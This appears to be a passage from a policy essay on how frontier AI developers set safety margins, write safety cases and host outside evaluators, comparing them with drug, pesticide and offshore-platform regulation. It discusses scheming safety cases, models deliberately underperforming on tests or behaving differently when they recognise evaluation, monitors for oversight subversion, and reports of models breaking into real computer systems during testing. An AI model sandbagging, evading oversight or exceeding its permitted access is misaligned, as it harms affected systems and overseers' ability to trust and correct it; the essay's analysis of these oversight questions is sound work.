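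A precautionary label can also benefit a developer. Once it has adopted the safeguards, it no longer has to show whether the model needs them, and it may never run the expensive test that would settle this. It may also prefer to say "as a precaution" than to state plainly that its product could help people make weapons. Not knowing whether the model needs the safeguards does little harm while they are strong, but it becomes a problem when the next threshold depends on how far the model is past the last one.

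Caution has drawbacks for everyone else too. If every new model gets the highest label, the labels no longer distinguish the dangerous models from the rest, and developers may be tempted to weaken the safeguards that the labels require.

### Who sets the margin

The chemical rule of dividing by 100 works, as far as it does, because a dose is a quantity, and there is good reason to expect a tenth of a dose to do less harm. Dividing a test score by 10 means nothing useful, because a model that scores 6% on a virology test is not a tenth as dangerous as one that scores 60%, and may not be dangerous at all.

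AI developers therefore have to put their margins elsewhere. They can put one in the scoring. OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers to estimate how well the model might do for someone who bypassed them, which is a little like assuming that people are more sensitive than rats. Developers can also set the threshold itself well below the level at which they expect harm.

Most frameworks also try to leave a margin of time. The developer looks for an easier ability that a model should acquire before the dangerous one, and prepares stronger safeguards when that ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart say the easier ability must really come first, and the gap must be long enough for the developer to test the model and finish the safeguards before the dangerous one arrives. They measure the gap in computing power, since developers train each generation of models with more of it. But they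 say nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one. Both abilities might arrive together if they depend on the same underlying improvement.

Toxicologists could later compare the factor of 10 with data on how differently people and animals respond, and they found some support for it. AI developers could do something similar with models they have already released, by recording and publishing the time between the first warning score and the first clear evidence of the dangerous ability. After a few generations of models, they would have a better reason to choose one margin over another.

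Until there is more evidence, somebody has to choose the safety margin. For food additives and pesticides, committees and agencies chose a factor of 100, and anyone could look it up before testing began. A manufacturer could not ask for a factor of 20 after seeing its results unless it had evidence to justify the change. Setting the factor in advance is an advantage even if 100 is arbitrary. For frontier AI, the company that makes the model usually chooses the margin and can change it from one model to the next.

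Companies know more than anyone else about what a stricter margin would cost them, but that doesn't make them reliable judges of it. In 1974 the American workplace safety agency proposed a limit of 1 part per million for vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. The limit had been 500, a figure from the ACGIH, until an emergency rule cut it to 50 shortly before the proposal. Manufacturers said the proposed limit was technically impossible to meet and would put them out of business. According to Majone, the agency weakened its final rule somewhat, and the 1 part per million level later proved less difficult and less expensive to meet than the industry had predicted.

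Majone thought that American officials caused confusion by combining health, cost and technical difficulty in a single number, because nobody could tell afterwards whether a limit showed what was safe or what was feasible. The Soviet system used two numbers, one for the level that scientists considered harmless and one for a temporary limit based partly on what factories could manage.

AI developers could publish two numbers in the same way. One would be the chance of serious harm that a company's experts think people should have to accept from a model. The other would be the chance the company will accept for now, given its competitors and the state of its safeguards. If the second number were much higher, the company would have to explain why, and others could see how much of the safety margin it had given up to stay in business.

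## Safety cases as submissions to a decision-maker

A company that has chosen a safety margin may still have to convince someone that its model stays within that margin. If the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines which side loses.

American law requires a manufacturer to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so if the trials are too small to tell, the drug stays off the market. For most dietary supplements, the burden of proof falls on the government. A company can sell a herbal pill without proving anything to the FDA. The agency must show that the pill is unsafe before it can remove it, so an ambiguous study would leave the pill on sale.

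This burden can be heavy even when the danger is well known. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not justified it well enough.

AI developers are mostly in the position of the supplement company. Under the Illinois Act, a developer can release a model without proving that it is safe, and it pays a penalty only if the attorney general shows that it broke the Act.

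For a while in 2026, practice in the United States was stricter than the law. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a testing programme for frontier models and described it as voluntary. *What Should Be Done*, a post by a former White House staffer in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the programme was compulsory pre-approval. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The post's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show to get a model approved. Without a standard for "safe enough", officials will find it easiest to keep refusing approval.

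In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Later that year Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They did not say who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them. A company that measures its own model this way has a lot of influence over when it must prove its safeguards adequate.

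### From nuclear plants to oil platforms

Many developers who accept a burden of proof have turned to the safety case to meet it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. They became much better known after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation to the regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

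Inspectors used to check a platform against a list of rules. Under the newer approach, the operator must work out what could go wrong on its own platform and argue that its precautions are good enough. The regulator no longer needs a rule for every design, and the operator can't defend itself by pointing out that it followed the rules. But the inspector has to know enough to find the weak points in the operator's argument, which is harder than checking a list.

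Safety cases appeal to people who work on AI because any fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, whereas a developer writing a safety case can choose whatever evidence suits the model.

### A case that a model cannot help hackers

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* what a safety case for hacking risks could look like. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the UK government's AI institute. Their template is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that its model could not do serious damage even without safeguards.

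The developer starts with a claim too broad to test and replaces it with successively narrower claims until it reaches one that a test score can support.

| Step | What the developer claims | Evidence it could offer | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Released in the stated way, the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | All the claims below | The developer has overlooked a kind of attack |
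| Risk model | The model cannot make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Research on threats, expert advice | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that does badly on certain hacking exercises could not help with the real attack | Experiments with people of different skill levels, expert estimates | Testers pick exercises the model is bad at |
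| Elicitation | The testers brought out everything the model can do | Records of the testing, outside review, extra training on similar tasks | An attacker has better methods or better training data |
| Result | The model scored below the apprentice's level | The scores, a second analysis | Somebody made a mistake in running or marking the test |

A risk model in this template combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest combinations, since an AI model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. The tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player tries to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. They are simple to mark because the player either finds the string or doesn't. One set covers discovering flaws and another covers exploiting them.

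To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. The best way to find out is to give people the exercises, although volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. The testers then run the model by itself, with a person helping it, or as an assistant to a novice. They keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further work makes little difference.

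Writing the argument out like this makes it easier to disagree with. An outside expert might accept the scores but think the testers measured the apprentices badly. In an ordinary system card, that expert would first have to work out whether the company's conclusion depended on the apprentices.

The template is weakest on new kinds of attack, which testers cannot list in advance. Goemans and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence: the developer will watch for such attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and has an emergency plan for taking the model offline. All three concern what the company would do after an attack, and none shows that the model could not carry one out. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim. Goemans and colleagues note that an attack could outpace the response, and that a company has strong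 reasons not to switch off its own product. The company also cannot recall a model that users have downloaded.

Inability arguments also fail once a model has the ability in question. By September 2026 OpenAI could not have used this template for Astra, which had just broken into a widely used browser. It would have had to argue either that Astra could not do serious harm with its safeguards in place (a control argument) or that Astra could do harm but reliably would not (a trustworthiness argument). Both are harder to support, because a control argument depends on how hard people have tried to get round the safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument depends on the model behaving the same way when it doesn't recognise a test.

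### How doubt adds up

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either established or not, but they acknowledge that developers would in practice have some degree of confidence in each one, and they suggest giving every claim a probability.

Suppose a developer is 95% sure that it chose the right risk models, 90% sure that its exercises are good stand-ins for real attacks, and 90% sure that its testers brought out the model's full ability. If the claims are independent, and the top claim needs all three, the developer's confidence in the top claim should be

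0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77.

Each of the three figures is reassuring on its own, but the argument has nearly one chance in four of failing somewhere. In a longer argument, with ten claims held at 95% each, confidence in the top claim falls to about 60%, and the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of every claim to raise it to 95%.

The claims probably aren't independent, since a careless team might get all three wrong. This dependence makes only a modest difference in this example, because confidence in all three together must lie between 75% and 90% however they are related.

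A failed argument means only that the developer has not shown the model to be safe, not that the model is dangerous. But an official who would restrict a model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, and who has 77% confidence in the safety case, should allow the release only if the chance of danger given a failed argument is below about 9%.

A developer can raise its confidence by offering two arguments when either would be enough. Google DeepMind did this in a 2025 safety case about scheming (where a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend). It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a good understanding of its own situation, and that it lacked at least one of them. If the company were 80% sure that each ability was missing, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 96% sure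 that at least one was missing. If both judgements could be wrong together, for example because Gemini deliberately did badly on both sets of tests, the figure could be as low as 80%.

### Assumptions that developers would have to justify

Some claims in the template have no evidence behind them. For example, Goemans and colleagues explicitly assume that they have identified every important reason why testers might underestimate a model. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify such assumptions to outside experts. They say a developer that could not do so should still run its tests, but should not use the results to argue that its model is safe.

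They list three assumptions behind tests of an existing model and seven behind the predictions developers make about the next model when they rely on early-warning abilities. The table leaves out two of the seven because they repeat earlier ones.

| Assumption | Harm by people misusing the model | Harm by the model on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have thought of every important way the model could do harm | Possibly justifiable, but difficult against a well-funded state | Much harder to justify, since the model may notice methods that people miss |
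| A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones | Possibly justifiable | Unclear how to justify it |
| Testers brought out enough of the model's ability | Possibly justifiable | Unclear how to justify it |
| Testers have thought of every important way the next model could do harm | Not yet justifiable | Not feasible to justify |
| The warning ability must come before the dangerous one | Not yet justifiable | Not yet justifiable |
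| The gap between them is long enough to act in | Not justifiable | Not justifiable |
| Testers are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Possibly justifiable, if developers must report honestly | The same |
| Forecasts of the next model's abilities are accurate | Not yet justifiable, for lack of a track record | The same |

This was their view in 2024, and researchers may since have made progress on parts of it. The assumption about forecasts is the easiest to improve. A developer could publish its predictions before each test and let others count how often they came true. After five or six models, outsiders would know whether to trust the forecasts, although Barnett and Thiergart warn that there may not be many generations of models before dangerous ones.

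### The habit of looking for support

People who write a safety case set out to show that something is safe, so they tend to notice evidence for this conclusion and miss evidence against it. An aircraft accident shows how much this can matter.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and left many of the listed hazards unresolved. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

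Safety engineers call this "paper safety". It can be worse than having no safety case, since people who believe somebody has already checked for a danger are less likely to look for it themselves. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think that this criticism applies to safety cases done badly. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and they keep revising the case until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its designers made throughout its development, not just because test aircraft haven't crashed. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have turned the safety case into a document for release day, in which a developer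 reports that it tested the finished model and found nothing wrong.

This is a fair complaint, but AI developers can't simply copy the engine makers, because developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it. A safety case that began earlier could still record, for instance, why the developer left certain biology papers out of the training data or chose a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

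Developers can also list the objections to their own case, which engineers call "defeaters". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example about a company called RobotCorp, with a table of defeaters collected from an earlier case, a group brainstorm and the drafting itself. Several would defeat an argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities, so the example relies mostly on oversight and other safeguards. Some defeaters remain open, and the paper warns readers not to take this as evidence that the case will fail. That is reasonable, since developers penalised for listing objections will list fewer. But the Nimrod's safety case also listed open hazards, and listing them did not get them fixed. A decision-maker needs to know which open objections would defeat the case if they were true.

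Outsiders are likely to find objections that a safety case's authors missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people, working about one day a week for three months, reviewed Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument and admitting some of its weaknesses. They also found that the company had not defined "severe harm", explained which Google staff would use the model and for what, or made clear whether the safety case had any part in the decision to release the model.

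The reviewers' most damaging criticism was of Google DeepMind's claim that a harmful model would need the stealth of a top human expert. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally good at hiding. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this, and they offered two counter-examples in which nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

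The second example is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both examples were also accidents. A company might be better at catching sabotage than mistakes, but a saboteur seems unlikely to find it harder to do damage than somebody who wasn't trying. The CrowdStrike update alone shows that one change, approved in the normal way, can do enormous harm before anybody reacts.

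The reviewers raised another problem, which has no close equivalent in other industries. The safety case relies on models lacking certain abilities, but Google DeepMind is working to improve one of them, a model's understanding of its own situation, because it makes the model more useful. A pesticide company, by contrast, isn't trying to make its weedkiller more poisonous to people. The reviewers wanted a safety case of this kind to state which observations would invalidate it.

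### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI began using safety cases in 2026 mainly because of what its models did during training and testing. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

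On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making this sort of evidence routine by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody designed.

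The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it, and monitors what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, among other measures, that developers would stop a run if the model recognised tests too often, and would keep records of its actions in storage that nobody can alter.

OpenAI's guidelines also address the problem of authors who look only for evidence that supports their safety case. Someone from another team would write a dissent that identifies flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team would have to reply. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the case would then go to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could stop the run. The company would need a plan for pausing training if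 new information undermined the case, and auditors would get enough access to check it.

Requiring every leader's agreement suits an argument in which one failed claim can invalidate the conclusion, because a single person who spots the failure can withhold agreement. But all of these leaders work for OpenAI, and pausing a run loses the company time against its competitors. A dissenter may also need the training team's goodwill later. It would help if OpenAI published the dissents, or at least how often a dissent has stopped a run.

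The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. They partly complement the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document for complying with California's law and the EU AI Act, which mostly covers models that customers already use. By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

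In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi called the guidelines a good list that would put the industry far ahead of its current practice if companies really followed it. He did not think that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about listing risks one by one, since the danger may be one that nobody listed. He also wanted the company to count attempted harmful behaviour as an incident even when something prevented it.

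Others doubt that documents are the main problem. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October essay that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, in The News International, reports that he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's complaint resembles Haddon-Cave's finding on the Nimrod, that the company had a safety case but the people around it weren't really asking whether the aircraft was safe.

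Other developers have taken similar steps under different names. Anthropic produces risk reports, and METR has reviewed them. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use, to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These would fit well as intermediate claims in a safety case. An outside team may also be more willing than OpenAI's staff to report that one of them is false.

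### Science, or advocacy with rules

A safety case resembles a lawyer's brief in that its writers know from the start which conclusion they want and organise the evidence to support it. Lawyers are expected to work this way, but a scientist who did so would worry other scientists.

An application to sell a new drug is partly advocacy too, since the manufacturer wants approval and chooses how to present its trials. Regulators can accept this because they publish their requirements in advance, examine the data themselves and can refuse the application. A safety case that a company writes, reviews and approves by itself lacks these protections. It may still help the company think clearly, but outsiders have less reason to believe its conclusion.

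Some of the research behind safety cases is ordinary science. Researchers can test whether scores on hacking exercises predict success against real systems, or whether extra training brings out an ability that a model has been hiding. They know much less about whether writing up the results as a safety case leads to better decisions. Feakins and colleagues note that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in other industries, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that a safety case can be used without benefit. The methods for judging a safety case are also immature. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case tried a formal method for weighing how strongly each test result supported each claim. They found that the exercise made them think harder, but its outputs were not directly useful.

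Researchers could test whether safety cases help reviewers find flaws. They could take a real set of test results and plant ten flaws in it, such as a badly measured human baseline or a missing type of attack. Half of the reviewers would get the results as a safety case and half as an ordinary system card. If those who read the safety case found no more flaws than the others, developers would have good reason to put the effort of writing safety cases into more tests instead, especially if the safety case also made reviewers more confident.

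## Who runs the tests, who pays and who sees the data

Reviewers of drug applications and safety cases mostly read about tests that the company ran or paid for. Drug and pesticide manufacturers bear the burden of proof and will keep the profits, so legislators have seen little reason to make taxpayers pay for the studies. If a government paid, it would also have to decide which of thousands of products to test, including many that their makers would later abandon.

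The company that pays for the data usually wants to keep them private. The studies for a new pesticide cost millions of dollars, and a rival could use the published reports to register a copy without running its own studies. As a compromise, American pesticide law prevents anyone else from using the first company's data to support an application for ten years, and for some time afterwards a rival that relies on them must offer to pay. Members of the public can ask the EPA for the safety studies on a registered pesticide, but they must declare that they don't work for a multinational pesticide company. Monsanto challenged these rules. In 1984 the Supreme Court agreed that such data could be a company's property, but held that a company that knew the terms when it submitted the data had little ground for complaint.

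### What sponsorship does to results

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have studied whether industry funding is linked to trial results by collecting trials of one kind of treatment, sorting them by who paid, and comparing the results. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has pooled these comparisons. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that a Cochrane review with 48 studies found company-funded studies more likely to report that a treatment worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude in the treatment's favour. The next version, in 2017, pooled 75 comparisons covering more than 8,000 trials and reached the same or similar results as earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

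Recent trials still show this pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry involvement. Results favoured the company's treatment in 92.1% of trials funded only by companies (279 of 303) and in 80.1% of trials funded jointly by companies and others (85 of 106).

This doesn't prove that the money changed the results. Companies pay for large trials of drugs that did well in small ones, so their drugs ought to succeed fairly often. Doctors also tend to cite successes, which would raise both percentages. But a sponsor can influence a result without fabricating data, by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, measuring patients when the drug looks best, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

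Sponsors do not always want the largest effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed bigger benefits when they had no industry money. A company needs to know whether a drug works before it spends heavily on human trials, while a university team needs something to publish. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies drew a conclusion favourable to the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others. That difference could be chance, but it fits with sponsorship affecting how people describe their data as well as the data themselves.

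An AI developer wants its model to score high on programming tests, which help to sell it, and low on weapons tests, where a high score would oblige the developer to add safeguards. When a programming score is poor, staff will suspect a fault in the set-up and look for it. They may simply record a poor weapons score, so that score can come out too low without anyone being dishonest.

Since the 1990s, drug regulators have added safeguards but still let companies pay for their own trials. Medical journals began refusing unregistered trials in 2005, and a 2007 American law made registration compulsory for most drug trials. The company must enter the trial and its main outcome in a public database within three weeks of enrolling the first patient, and must usually report the results within a year of finishing. Anyone can then see if results are missing, or if a company planned to count heart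 attacks but reported cholesterol levels instead. FDA inspectors also visit hospitals to compare trial records with patients' files.

Registration doesn't stop a company from choosing a weak competitor, and it gives outsiders little data. Of the 409 trials, 359 had a full public protocol, but only 5 had openly available data. AI evaluation has no register, so a developer could run six tests and report four without leaving any public record of the other two.

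### Who tests AI models, and on what terms

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and they skip some of the most useful ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, checked whether seven companies had run human uplift trials like the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. Only Anthropic had run one. It gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. A trial with groups that small can detect only a large effect.

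OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had shared o3 before release with the American and British government institutes and with three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). They tested early versions as well as the final candidates. In February 2025 the American institute chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator, as the company announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The arrangement spared the government the cost of building its own testing facilities, and developers could choose whether to share their results with it. Four months later Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale.

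The terms on which private evaluators work used to be hard to find out. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with them. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. The contract terms and the evaluators' own findings about an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. Evaluators may publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay every evaluator, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some evaluators decline the money.

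An evaluator that depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be tactful, whatever this year's contract says. Apollo Research sets out its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It charges the companies it tests a market rate, accepts no other grants or investments from them, and removes staff with a financial interest from the work. METR relies more on donors, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

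### How much access a tester needs

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary for the terms of access. They distinguish three things a company can grant (use of the model, information about it, and time) and combine them into three levels of access.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
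|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions, read the model's reasoning, use versions without safety training or filters | Topics left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, how well the safeguards perform | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also how the company ran its internal tests and set up the model | Large jumps in ability |
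| 3 | Also examine and alter the model's internal activity, and test its filters separately | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | Cases where the release depends on the result |

Each further kind of access makes it harder for a dangerous ability to escape notice. Testers who can only ask questions have to ask a difficult one many times to find out how often the model gets it right. Seeing the probability that the model gives to the correct answer lets them learn much the same from far fewer attempts. Retraining can bring out an ability that would otherwise stay hidden, and information about the company's own tests lets outsiders look for what those tests missed. When METR tested one of OpenAI's models, it got only OpenAI's assurance that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

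The European Union's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think the three levels of access match three standards the Code mentions, but they concede that the Code can be read in other ways. The Code is clearer about time, treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of two of Anthropic's 2025 models had about a week. Anyone who began testing GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI's August announcement also had fewer than 20 working days.

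Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. Testers who see a model's internal probabilities can work out some of its design. They also learn which tricks get past its filters, and those who test models from several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues propose protections used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on company premises, and software that lets testers examine a model without copying it. They conclude that companies can already provide the second level of access.

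This is probably right, but security is a real concern. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small nonprofit that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, which is a reason to do the most sensitive work on the companies' own machines.

### When the developer stops the tests

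A developer can also suspend outside testing. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks and announced on 31 August that they had resumed with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

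Anthropic was right to stop tests that were harming other people's systems. But during the halt, outsiders could not produce new evidence of this kind about its unreleased models. A pesticide company that stops a required study cannot register its product until somebody finishes the study, but Anthropic could legally have released a new model in that time without any outside cybersecurity tests.

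### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would work on the premises, watch training as it happens and talk to staff. This would address a weakness of testing before release, which comes too late to catch harm that a model does inside the company.

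Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and admitted that there was no settled system for paying evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

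Negotiations with the nonprofits were harder. Both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But on 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six people have desks, company computers and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models, partly because METR also works for Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a finding, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that even METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

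The four outside organisations that OpenAI agreed to host in November got narrower tasks, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Customer data, legal advice and model design are off limits |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
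| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with staff interviews mostly limited to people OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no publication about internal-only models |
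| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful, and no law obliged OpenAI to host them, but they fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. According to thezvi, no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

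OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Those employees may be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an employee who knows about a problem now has a reason not to tell an assessor.

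In September, Charnock and others had suggested something closer to the original promise. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposed continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising urgent problems. The assessments would start with how companies monitor their own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

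### Whether these evaluators are independent

The main objection is that evaluators depend on the developer, which chooses them, decides what they see and can decline to invite them back. The field is also small, so people who assess a company this year may hope to work there next year. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors do include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. According to thezvi, Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. The refusal reflects well on Goodfire's motives, but the offer shows how close an assessor and its subject can be.

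Evaluators may also have to judge their own work. SecureBio is reviewing the biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. According to a profile titled *SecureBio*, the organization had earlier helped develop several of the tests Anthropic used on its Claude Mythos Preview model. An expert who wrote a test is well placed to explain it but less likely to notice if it measures the wrong thing.

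The argument for letting developers test their own models is that nobody else could. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its openly downloadable models might become if misused, it retrained them to be as harmful as possible. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods instead. It changed some of the work in response and published its reasons where it didn't. A government inspector without a background in AI could not have given that advice.

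METR's record is also the best evidence so far that an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can criticise the developer and keep working with it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI systems doing AI research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the widest access any evaluator has had there. This is only one case, though, and an evaluator that lost its access for being too critical would have little left to publish.

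Independence is also of limited use without enough people. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI gave them six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell said of the METR team at Anthropic that six people who also design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and will miss things.

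### What a remedy would require, and its price

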